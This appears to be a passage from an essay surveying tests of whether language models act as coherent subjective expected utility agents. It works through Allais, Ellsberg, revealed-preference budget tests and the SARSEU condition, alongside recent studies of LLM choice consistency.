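Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a certain startup survives. A model told to act as a venture capitalist values the ticket at 60 cents, and the same model told to act as a cautious bank lender values it at 20 cents. If both answers belong to one agent, a trader can sell the agent the ticket for 60 cents and buy it back for 20, so the agent loses 40 cents whether or not the startup survives. If they belong to two agents, this is an ordinary disagreement. In *Revealed Rationality*, Isaiah Andrews (2026) recommends fixing one role for each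 batch of questions and testing consistency only within it. Andrews remarks that it is not clear that probabilities given in different roles should agree.

Random sampling creates a similar problem within one role. Suppose the model ranks tea over coffee over juice in a third of conversations, coffee over juice over tea in another third, and juice over tea over coffee in the rest. If a researcher asks each question in many fresh conversations and takes the majority answer, tea beats coffee, coffee beats juice and juice beats tea, each by two to one. The network as a whole then appears to violate P1, even though the ranking in every conversation is transitive.

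The choice of agent also determines what counts as evidence. Each new conversation starts from the same network, with no memory of earlier ones unless the product stores notes and adds them to the prompt. If a user asks the same question in different words in two new conversations, the model receives no relevant evidence in between, so a different probability is a sign of incoherence. Andrews would count such differences as violations. Within one conversation, however, a user's message may contain real information, and Bayes' rule may require the probability to change.

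Even there, Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to make consistency over time a condition for belief. Philosophers agree much less about consistency over time than about consistency at a single moment. Richard Pettigrew, for example, holds that there are good arguments for planning to update by Bayes' rule, but no good argument that an agent who later departs from the plan is irrational.

Defining the agent narrowly makes coherence easier to achieve but less useful to know about. If the agent is the model within a single conversation, and that conversation has only one question, there is no other answer for the first to conflict with. A hospital that asks a model thousands of questions in separate conversations needs the answers to be consistent with each other, so the relevant agent for the hospital is probably the network in the role it has been assigned there.

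### Coherent but wrong

Even a prior that passes all these tests may be inaccurate. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom of subjective expected utility with a terrible prior and a terrible utility function. The axioms constrain only how an agent's answers relate to one another, so satisfying them doesn't show that the answers match the world.

A model can also be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to each of 200 statements and 120 of them turn out to be true, so it is perfectly calibrated on this set. But suppose 100 of the statements form 50 pairs, such as "it will rain in Oslo on Friday" and "it will not rain in Oslo on Friday". The probabilities in each pair add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so the model is incoherent on all 50 pairs. Exactly 50 of these paired statements are true, and the model is calibrated overall only because 70 of the other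 100 are true.

Evidence can correct a bad prior, but coherence does not ensure a quick correction. If a coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, an agent with a Beta(1, 1) prior gives heads a probability of 0.75 after 8 heads in 10 flips. An agent with a Beta(100, 100) prior needs 800 heads in 1,000 flips to reach the same probability. An agent who starts out certain that the coin is fair satisfies Bayes' rule at every flip but stays at 0.5 forever.

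## Choices between lotteries and urns

Over lunch in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to make two choices between lotteries, and Savage's answers violated his own sure-thing principle. Savage included the problem in his book two years later and explained why he had changed one of his answers. Allais's problem and a later one by the American economist Daniel Ellsberg became the standard counterexamples to the principle. Many of the lottery questions that researchers now give language models are based on them.

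### The Allais problem on 100 tickets

Savage restated the problem as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. The chooser picks between A and B and then, in a separate problem, between C and D.

| Act | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. They also choose D over C, because the chances of winning are almost the same, 10 percent against 11, and D's prize is five times as large. The table shows why P2 forbids this combination:

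1. On tickets 12 to 100, A and B both pay $500,000, so these tickets give no reason to prefer A to B.
2. On the same tickets, C and D both pay nothing, so they give no reason to prefer D to C.
3. On tickets 1 to 11, A pays exactly what C pays, and B pays exactly what D pays.
4. Anyone who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D.

No utility function is consistent with the common choice of A over B and D over C. Let *u* be the utility of a prize, with *u*($0) = 0. When A is compared with B, the shared 0.89 × *u*($500,000) cancels. Preferring A to B therefore requires 0.11 × *u*($500,000) to be greater than 0.10 × *u*($2,500,000), while preferring D to C requires the reverse. After drawing up the table, Savage switched from D to C and concluded that he had corrected an error.

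Defenders of the common choice reply that drawing ticket 1 would hurt more under B than under D, because the holder of B has turned down a certain fortune. If "nothing, after giving up a fortune" is a different consequence from "nothing", choosing A and D no longer violates P2. But redescribing consequences this freely can make almost any pattern of choices fit the axiom.

In Allais's problem, people are told the odds. A person who chooses A and D can accept that each ticket has a 1 percent chance of being drawn, and depart from Savage's theory only in how they combine probabilities with utilities. Ellsberg's problem raises doubt about whether people's choices reflect consistent probabilities at all.

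### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's urn, described in a 1961 paper, holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bettor chooses between a bet that a ball drawn from the urn will be red and a bet that it will be black, and then between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
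| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly bet on red in the first pair and on black or yellow in the second. Both bets have a known number of winning balls, 30 for red and 60 for black or yellow. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

Suppose the bettor has probabilities *P*(R), *P*(B) and *P*(Y) for the three colours. Preferring red to black means that *P*(R) > *P*(B). Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow means that *P*(B) + *P*(Y) > *P*(R) + *P*(Y), which simplifies to *P*(B) > *P*(R). No probabilities satisfy both conditions. Because every bet pays either $100 or nothing, the contradiction holds however the bettor values money. The preferences also violate P2, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow, and both bets in each pair pay the same on yellow.

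### The dispute over ambiguity aversion

Savage would count the Ellsberg choice as a mistake. Many economists disagree, arguing that the bettor has no evidence that singles out one probability for black, so Savage's demand for a single number would require false precision. The number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60, so the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a cautious agent keep the whole set of probabilities and judge each bet by its worst case. In the first choice, the worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. In the second, it is 1/3 for red or yellow and 2/3 for black or yellow. The rule therefore recommends red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second, which is what most people choose.

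One reply, from the American statistician Howard Raiffa, is that a bettor facing an urn of red and black balls in an unknown proportion can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. The chance of winning is then exactly one half, whatever the urn contains. A bettor who can choose the colour therefore has no reason to pay extra for an urn with a known half-and-half mix.

A second reply is that the worst-case rule can lead a bettor to pay to avoid information. Suppose a bettor with Ellsberg's urn already holds a ticket that pays $100 on yellow, and can have it pay on either red or black as well. Under the worst-case rule, the bettor initially prefers to add black, which guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning. If the bettor is then told that the ball is not yellow, updating each probability in the set by Bayes' rule gives red a chance between 1/3 and 1, and black a chance between 0 and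 2/3, so the bettor switches to red. A bettor who foresaw this switch would value the bet at $33 with the announcement and $67 without it, and so would pay up to $33 not to hear it.

Defenders of ambiguity aversion can answer the charge of dynamic inconsistency with updating rules from Hanany and Klibanoff, who also proved the general link between dynamic consistency and Bayes' rule. These rules let an ambiguity-averse agent stick to its plan. The agent's new beliefs then depend on what it had planned, so it gives up consequentialism, the condition that only outcomes still possible should matter. Whether that is worse than picking an arbitrary probability for black depends on values as much as logic. If a language model makes the Ellsberg choices, then no single prior explains its bets, but it has not necessarily reasoned badly.

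### Four axioms and an unknown urn

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested open-weight models from three families: Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and Olmo 3 with 7 billion. Qwen3 can answer at once or reason first, and Olmo 3 has a separate version for each, so the two ways of answering can be compared within a family. They tested the models against von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, which concern lotteries with stated odds, so their main results provide little evidence about whether a model has probabilities of its own.

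Tak and colleagues tested completeness, the requirement that an agent can rank any two options, by presenting each pair of options, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow, in both orders. A model failed if it called the options incomparable or changed its choice with the order. This mainly tests sensitivity to order, since a model that always picks the first option fails even though it always makes a choice.

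To test transitivity, the experimenters asked for every pairwise comparison among three options and looked for cycles. One set consisted of telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that results in a death, and staying silent, which also results in a death.

Tak and colleagues tested continuity by offering the model $20 for certain or a lottery paying $30 with probability *p* and $10 otherwise. They raised *p* from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five points and expected the model to switch from the sure $20 to the lottery once. A model that switches more than once has rejected the lottery at better odds after accepting it at worse ones. No finite set of questions can confirm continuity itself, and the same is true of Savage's P6.

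Independence is the counterpart of the sure-thing principle for lotteries with known odds. It requires that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which one is preferred. In one example, the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain. The model chose between a 67 percent chance of $30 and a 67 percent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. One option is plainly better and neither offers certainty, so almost anyone who makes the Allais choice would get this question right, and a model could pass such questions and still choose A and D.

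Tak and colleagues report that models that reasoned first complied more often, across families and sizes, while models that answered at once often failed even basic requirements. The difference also appeared when the prompt set no goal. When choosing between a sure amount and a gamble whose average payoff was 5 to 15 percent higher or lower, Qwen3 with reasoning switched sharply from one to the other at the point where the two were worth the same. Without reasoning, models often gambled at nearly the same rate whatever the average payoff.

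Reasoning did not make every choice coherent. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave an average of $7.89 as the most it would pay for small items such as mugs and notebooks, but $5.17 as the least it would accept to sell them. A trader who took these prices at face value could sell the model an item and buy it back at an average profit of $2.72. Prompts that assigned an emotion also changed the choices. Qwen3 almost never gambled when prompted to act afraid, and it gambled more when prompted to act angry, even when the gamble was worth less on average than the sure amount.

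One chain of reasoning illustrates Herrmann and Levinstein's worry about whether models care about money. When offered $20 or $30, the larger Qwen3 wrote that an AI cannot receive money and that "Indifferent" might be the right answer, then chose the $30.

The test of ambiguity aversion resembles Ellsberg's. The model could bet on drawing red from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified mix, for the same prize. Most models chose the urn with the known mix almost every time, far more often than people typically do. Olmo 3's non-reasoning version mostly followed the order of the options, which made it seem neutral. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 behaved erratically.

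These results are weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than they look, because the model could bet only on red. A model that thinks the unknown urn probably contains fewer red balls than black should choose the known urn, which is consistent with Savage's axioms. To rule this out, an experimenter must also offer the bet on black. A model that strictly prefers the known urn both times would need a probability below one half for each colour, but the two probabilities must sum to one. A model that gives each colour exactly one half is indifferent, though, and might still choose the known urn every time. Raising the unknown urn's prize slightly, say from $30 to $31, would distinguish indifference from a real preference.

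### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave risky choices to 20 models and to 360 people in the United States. They built the questions from three pairs of lotteries and varied the order, the wording and the presentation of the odds. The models fell into two groups, reasoning models (including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and conversational models (including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5).

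The benchmark was an agent that always takes the option with the higher average payoff. Across all versions of the questions, the leading reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the benchmark's. The correlations were below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. Ge and colleagues note that they selected lotteries on which people tend to depart from the benchmark, so the human figure probably exaggerates the difference between people and the models.

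Savage's axioms do not require maximising average payoff. A retired teacher can satisfy every axiom and still prefer a certain $50,000 to an even chance of $110,000, for example if the first $50,000 matters more to them than the next $60,000. The benchmark would mark this choice as wrong. The correlation therefore measures agreement with one particular utility function, in which every dollar adds the same utility.

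Swapping the order of the lotteries is a better test of coherence, because no utility function makes a lottery more valuable when it is presented first. Reasoning models gave nearly the same answers in either order, but the order strongly affected the conversational models' answers.

The results for framing were similar. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the classic example in 1979. In one problem, people get $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the other, they get $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both problems are choices between ending up with $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second. In the questions from Ge and colleagues, switching between gains and losses had little effect on reasoning models,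 but conversational models were very sensitive to it, more so than the human participants.

Ge and colleagues also compared described odds with experienced ones. A description might give a 70 percent chance of $100, while a history lists the payoffs from 20 or 100 earlier draws. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose similarly in both cases. The leading conversational models and most of the smaller open reasoning models deviated much further from the benchmark when they saw histories.

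Such a gap isn't necessarily incoherent, because a history of draws leaves the true odds uncertain. If a history has 15 wins in 20 draws, an agent with a Beta(1, 1) prior gives the next win a probability of 16/22, or about 0.73, and a different prior would give a different probability. But GPT-5.1 changed little under the same uncertainty, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the large shifts in conversational models. Many models also came closer to the benchmark with 100 draws than with 20, which suggests that the length of the text was not the obstacle.

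To find the source of the split, the experimenters compared open models from the same family. Training for mathematical reasoning moved models from the conversational group to the reasoning group. A version of Qwen2.5 trained for mathematics belonged with the reasoning models, unlike the ordinary version of the same size. Asking a conversational model to explain its choice mathematically did not have the same effect as this training. Asking for a one-sentence explanation usually brought the model's choices closer to the benchmark, but asking for a mathematical one often undid part of that gain.

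### Transitivity when answers vary

Because a model can answer the same question differently in different samples, an experimenter has to decide what transitivity means for choice probabilities. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used two definitions. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it choose A over C at least half the time. The mixture model allows the ranking to change from one answer to the next, provided every ranking is itself transitive. For any three options, this implies that

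*P*(A over B) + *P*(B over C) − *P*(A over C) ≤ 1.

The earlier model that ranked tea, coffee and juice in three different ways chose tea over coffee and coffee over juice with probability 2/3 each, but tea over juice with probability only 1/3. These probabilities violate weak stochastic transitivity but satisfy the mixture model exactly, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

Song and colleagues had ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models make 60,000 choices between gambles from human experiments, some of them from a 1969 study by Tversky. In one set, the gambles run from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, and each step trades a little of the prize for slightly better odds. People may take the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because the odds are so close, but choose the better odds when comparing the two ends. These choices form a cycle, which violates transitivity. Only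 11 of 600 statistical tests on the models gave substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, which are further trained to converse and follow instructions, and seven came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct.

The low number is weaker evidence of consistent preferences than it seems. Song and colleagues limited each answer to a single token and combined the results from both orders of each pair. A model that always picked the first gamble would therefore appear to choose each gamble half the time, as would one that answered at random. Both satisfy the two definitions, because every probability is one half. The models without violations may therefore include some with consistent preferences and some with none.

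### Why newer models sometimes look less rational

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the results for reasoning models. They asked each of 12 models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families 16 questions from psychology, and collected 100 answers to each. Six questions were about preferences, such as Kahneman and Tversky's framing problem, and ten were about beliefs.

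Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like and less rational answers to questions about preferences, but more rational answers to questions about beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly and the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five. The large Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, but it gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions.

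Most of the conflict comes from differences between the models tested. All twelve date from before reasoning models, so "more advanced" here means a larger or later model that still answers immediately. Age alone does not explain the conflict, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are newer than all twelve and still behaved like conversational models in Ge and colleagues' experiments. Both sets of results can be true if conversational models become more human-like as they get larger, while training in reasoning moves models towards maximising average payoff. Ge and colleagues found that larger open models were generally closer to people, but also closer to the benchmark.

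The questions and the scoring account for some of the rest. Bini and colleagues used the psychologists' original wording, which may have appeared in the models' training data together with the usual human answers. Ge and colleagues changed the classic problems to make this less likely. The studies also define rationality differently. For the framing problem, Bini and colleagues count an answer as rational only if the model takes the certain amount both times. But an agent who likes risk could gamble both times without violating expected utility theory, and one who maximises average payoff has no reason to prefer either option, since both are worth $1,500 on average. A model could therefore match Ge and colleagues' benchmark perfectly and still fail this question.

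Evidence from open models gives little support to Bini and colleagues' suggestion that training on human ratings makes preferences more human-like. Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same models after successive stages of training and found no systematic effect from the stage that teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. Instructing the twelve models to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility made them modestly more rational. Running the 16 questions on current reasoning models would settle how much of the conflict is due to the models and how much to the questions.

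### Utilities that grow more coherent with scale

Lottery questions have recognisable right answers, at least for someone who wants to maximise money. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead asked 23 models to choose between descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They used 500 descriptions and asked about each pair in both orders.

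To turn the choices into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that each outcome's utility varies from answer to answer around an average *μ*, with variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

Φ[(*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time. The more accurately such utilities predict choices that played no part in fitting them, the closer the model comes to having a single ranking.

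The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Cycles among three outcomes were also rarer in larger models. They occurred in less than 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with about a quarter if answers were random. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the same method to seven newer models and found that the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average.

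Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether a model's utility for a lottery matches the expected utility of its outcomes. If a model's utilities are 0 for nothing and 2 for $100, an even chance of each should have a utility of 1. They estimated the utilities of such lotteries from further choices and found that the average error shrank as models became more capable. The error also shrank for uncertain events without stated odds. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.

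The election example comes closest to Savage because the model has to supply its own probabilities, but it tests them only weakly. If a model values all the plausible candidates about equally, any set of probabilities gives about the same average utility. The method measures the distance between two utilities by how reliably the model chooses one outcome over the other, whereas Savage, and von Neumann and Morgenstern before him, measured it through gambles. Small errors in the lottery test are good evidence for expected utility only if the two measures agree.

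### A stress test with ladders of outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that utilities fitted to a fixed list of outcomes give too little information about how a model would judge new outcomes. They took statements from the list used by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote three worse and three better variations on each, making seven-step ladders. In an example from their laboratory, MINT, the lowest step is a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes. The researchers kept 100 ladders after people and another model had checked them.

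The models compared every step with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better step over a given statement at least as often as a worse one. If it prefers step 5 to step 4 and step 4 to the outside statement, but the outside statement to step 5, its preferences form a cycle, which violates P1. Averaged across the 16 model configurations, only 59.5 percent of the seven-step sequences met this standard at every step. The models could usually identify the better step, choosing it in 97.3 percent of direct comparisons between two steps of a ladder.

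| Model | Sequences without a dip, reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, and it helped the smallest most. The other gains were small, and GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning. Larger models did not always do better, since GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the full model both with and without reasoning.

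The conflict with Mazeika and colleagues is smaller than it looks from the headline figures. A sequence has six steps up and fails if there is a dip at any of them. If dips occur independently, a pass rate of 59.5 percent means a dip at about one step in twelve. Neighbouring steps are also much more alike than two outcomes drawn from a list of 500, so they are easier to confuse. Ajayi and colleagues found that a step's position on the ladder usually helped predict the model's choices, and they accept that a model may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring steps.

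The test can also be too easy. A model that chooses the outside statement over every step of a ladder never produces a dip, so it passes even if it doesn't distinguish between the steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its choices changed unusually little from the bottom of the ladders to the top, so part of its score may come from sequences like this.

Together, the two studies suggest that large models rank outcomes fairly consistently when the outcomes are very different, but unreliably when the differences are small. Both rely on what *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) classes as stated preferences, where a model is asked which of two descriptions it prefers and its answer has no consequences.

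The form of a question can affect a model's stated preferences as much as the outcomes do. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether six models' numerical judgments of how strongly they preferred one thing to another could all come from a single utility function, and rejected this for every model. Different types of question gave different values for the same items. The differences were often large relative to the price, and sometimes reversed which offer ranked higher. The test assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same, so a changing value of money could look like inconsistency. Even so, a company that used these models to estimate what its customers want could get a different answer by asking about the same items in another way.

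## Testing for a single prior and utility with finitely many choices

Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible act, but an experiment collects only a few dozen or a few thousand choices, so the theorem does not apply even if all of them satisfy the axioms.

Andrews, in the August 2026 version of *Revealed Rationality*, proposes closing this gap with revealed-preference theory, which economists have developed since the 1930s to study what people buy. Each of its theorems gives a condition that a finite list of choices meets if and only if some utility function, or some prior and utility function together, would produce every choice on the list. If a model's choices meet the condition, no further test of the same choices could show that they violate that standard, but adding the model's next choice to the list could reveal a violation.

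### Contradictions between budgets

Suppose a shopper has $12 a day to spend on apples and loaves of bread. On Monday, apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 5 loaves. On Tuesday, apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and the shopper buys 5 apples and 2 loaves. Tuesday's basket would have cost only $9 on Monday, so the shopper seems to prefer Monday's basket. But Monday's basket would have cost only $9 on Tuesday, which implies the opposite. No utility function that rises with the amount of food fits both purchases.

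A contradiction can also run through a chain of purchases. Let *x*ₜ be the basket bought at prices *p*ₜ, and *p*ₜ · *x*ₛ the cost of basket *x*ₛ at those prices. An agent who buys *x*ₜ when *x*ₛ costs no more directly reveals a preference for *x*ₜ over *x*ₛ. A chain of such comparisons reveals a preference for the first basket over the last. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, requires that

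if the agent has revealed a preference for *x*ₜ over *x*ₛ, directly or through a chain, then *p*ₛ · *x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₛ · *x*ₛ.

In other words, the agent never buys a basket if its choices have revealed a strictly cheaper one to be at least as good. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function accounts for all of them. For money, concave means that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before.

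Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how badly a list fails. A purchase counts as evidence of preference over another basket only if the other basket would have cost at most a fraction *e* of what the agent spent. The index is the highest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. The shopper's index is 0.75, because the shopper spent $12 each day and each basket would have cost $9 at the other day's prices. An index of 1 means that GARP holds, except when two baskets cost exactly the same. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random avoids such ties with probability one.

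### Budget tests on GPT-3.5 and o1-mini

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. They told the model to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods at 25 random pairs of prices. Depending on the task, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each set of 25 decisions 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people. The table shows the average index, including two variations for the model.

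| Domain | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, choice of 11 baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The rewording replaced "1 point = X units" with "Y points = 1 unit", which left every budget unchanged. Both variations worsened the model's results more than people's.

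The high scores in the original wording were not luck, since 99.9 percent of simulated agents that chose at random violated GARP. But an agent that always spends half its points on each good also gets a perfect score, whatever the goods are. GPT-3.5 departed slightly from that rule by spending more on whichever good was cheaper, but it behaved almost the same way in every domain. Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions with one parameter for the weight on one of the two goods (or on the better outcome, for risk) and another for how readily the agent switches to the cheaper good. The model's weights were between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four domains, and its switching parameters between 0.47 and 0.52. For people, the ranges were 0.51 to 0.74 and 0.33 to 0.98. The model was therefore probably applying one numerical rule to budget problems, whether they involved a stranger's income or tomatoes.

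Using only two goods also makes the test easier to pass, because every violation of GARP then includes a direct clash between two baskets, like the shopper's. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) note in *Ever since Ellsberg* that with three or more goods, choices can pass every pairwise check and still form a longer cycle. Andrews therefore suggests that richer settings would be a more demanding test of language models, since they can answer far more questions than people can.

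Adding goods without adding budgets makes the test easier to pass. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) prove that the share of possible choices that satisfy GARP approaches 100 percent as the number of goods grows and the number of budgets stays fixed. In their simulations, based on the spread of real grocery prices, over 90 percent of random choices passed with ten budgets and nine goods, and 95 percent passed with fifty budgets and twenty goods. Requiring more of the utility function makes the test stricter. With ten budgets and 24 goods, the pass rate fell from 99.96 percent to 0.5 percent when total utility had to be the sum of separate utilities from six groups of goods. Expected utility is a requirement of this kind, because it adds up utilities from different states.

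Assigning a model a role can also change the result. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave a similar two-good task to o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The average index was 0.916 for a basic assistant, 0.298 for an economist and 0.127 for a biotechnology expert. Wen counted 99 violations in 100 runs for the basic assistant, 100 for the economist and 88 for the biotechnology expert, so the specialist roles made contradictions larger but not clearly more common. A second set of runs with the basic assistant gave 70 violations and an index of 0.850.

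The biotechnologist's index is suspiciously low. An agent would score about that if it spent everything on the more expensive good both when the price ratio is eight to one and when it is one to eight. A model would make these choices if it tried to buy the cheaper good but mistook units per point for points per unit. Wen also lists GPT-3.5's index as 0.873, although Chen and colleagues reported at least 0.997 in every domain. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that expertise itself makes a model less consistent.

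*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. It recommends treating them as diagnostics of a trained system rather than evidence of a stable utility function. The effect of rewording prices on GPT-3.5 supports this advice.

### A condition for one prior

GARP tests for a utility function over baskets, and that function need not involve beliefs. To test for a prior, an experimenter can replace the apples and loaves with claims that each pay $1 if a particular state occurs. A basket of claims is then an act in Savage's sense, with sums of money as its consequences.

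Suppose an agent makes two purchases:

| Purchase | Price of a claim on state 1 | Price of a claim on state 2 | Claims bought | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2 | $1 | (5, 4) | $14 |
| Second | $1 | $2 | (40, 41) | $122 |

These choices satisfy GARP. At the first prices, the second basket would have cost $121, more than the agent spent. The choices therefore reveal only a preference for the second basket over the first, and one comparison cannot form a cycle.

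No single prior fits, though. In the first purchase, the agent could have bought (4, 5) for $13. It chose the larger sum in state 1 instead, so it must consider state 1 more likely. In the second purchase, it could have bought (41, 40) for $121, but chose the larger sum in state 2. This violates Savage's P4, because the agent bets on state 1 when the prizes are $5 and $4, and on state 2 when they are $41 and $40.

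If utility is concave, we can also calculate how far apart the implied probabilities are. Let *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ be the probabilities of the states, and *u*′(*x*) the utility of a little extra money for someone who has *x*. If the agent has spent its budget in the best way, the last dollar spent on either claim adds the same expected utility, so

*μ*₁/*μ*₂ = (*p*₁/*p*₂) × *u*′(*x*₂)/*u*′(*x*₁).

In the first purchase, the price ratio is 2, and extra money is worth at least as much at $4 as at $5, so *μ*₁/*μ*₂ is at least 2. In the second, the price ratio is 1/2, and extra money is worth no more at $41 than at $40, so *μ*₁/*μ*₂ is at most 1/2. The probability of state 1 would therefore have to be both at least 2/3 and at most 1/3, which is impossible.

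Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, extended this reasoning to any finite number of states and purchases. Their condition is the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility, or SARSEU. It applies to every list of pairs of payoffs that meets three requirements:

1. In each pair, the first payoff is larger than the second.
2. Each state appears as often among the first payoffs as among the second.
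3. Each purchase appears as often among the first payoffs as among the second.

Each pair has a price ratio, which is the price of the claim behind the first payoff divided by the price of the claim behind the second. SARSEU requires that the product of these ratios never exceed 1.

Requirement 2 makes the unknown probabilities cancel, and requirement 3 cancels the unknown value of an extra dollar in each budget. This leaves a product of ratios of *u*′, which is at most 1 because *u* is concave and the first payoff in each pair is larger. In the example, the pairs (5, 4) and (41, 40) meet all three requirements. The product of their price ratios is (2/1) × (2/1) = 4, which is more than 1, so the purchases violate SARSEU.

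Echenique and Saito proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies SARSEU if and only if some prior that gives every state a positive probability and some increasing, concave utility function would together produce every purchase. They also gave an efficient algorithm for checking the condition. Their theorem does for a list of purchases what Savage's does for a complete set of preferences, but it covers only money and agents who do not like risk. A risk-loving agent with a stable prior could therefore fail SARSEU. A love of risk can't explain the failure in the example, because the argument from (4, 5) and (41, 40) did not use concavity.

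Utility that varies with the state could explain these choices. If the agent considers the states equally likely, both purchases are optimal when an extra dollar has the following values. In state 1, it is worth 2 units of utility when the agent has $5 and 0.4 when the agent has $40. In state 2, it is worth 1 unit at $4 and 0.8 at $41. For state-dependent utility, Echenique and Saito give a weaker condition that compares payoffs only within the same state. Choices that fail SARSEU but pass this condition raise Aumann's problem again, since either the agent's beliefs or the value of money in each state could be responsible.

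People usually fail SARSEU too. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty: An Experimental Study in Market Settings*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) found that most participants' choices fit some utility function. Participants responded to prices in the direction that subjective expected utility predicts, but not enough to be consistent with it. Students in a laboratory and a general sample of Americans gave essentially the same results. The worst-case rule that explains Ellsberg's choices explained no more of the data than subjective expected utility did.

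### Andrews's measure of failure

SARSEU either holds or fails, but evaluators and developers may want to know how close a model came to satisfying it. Andrews weakens the first requirement so that a pair counts only if *e* times the first payoff exceeds the second. *E* is the highest *e* between 0 and 1 at which no violation remains, and 1 − *E* is the penalty.

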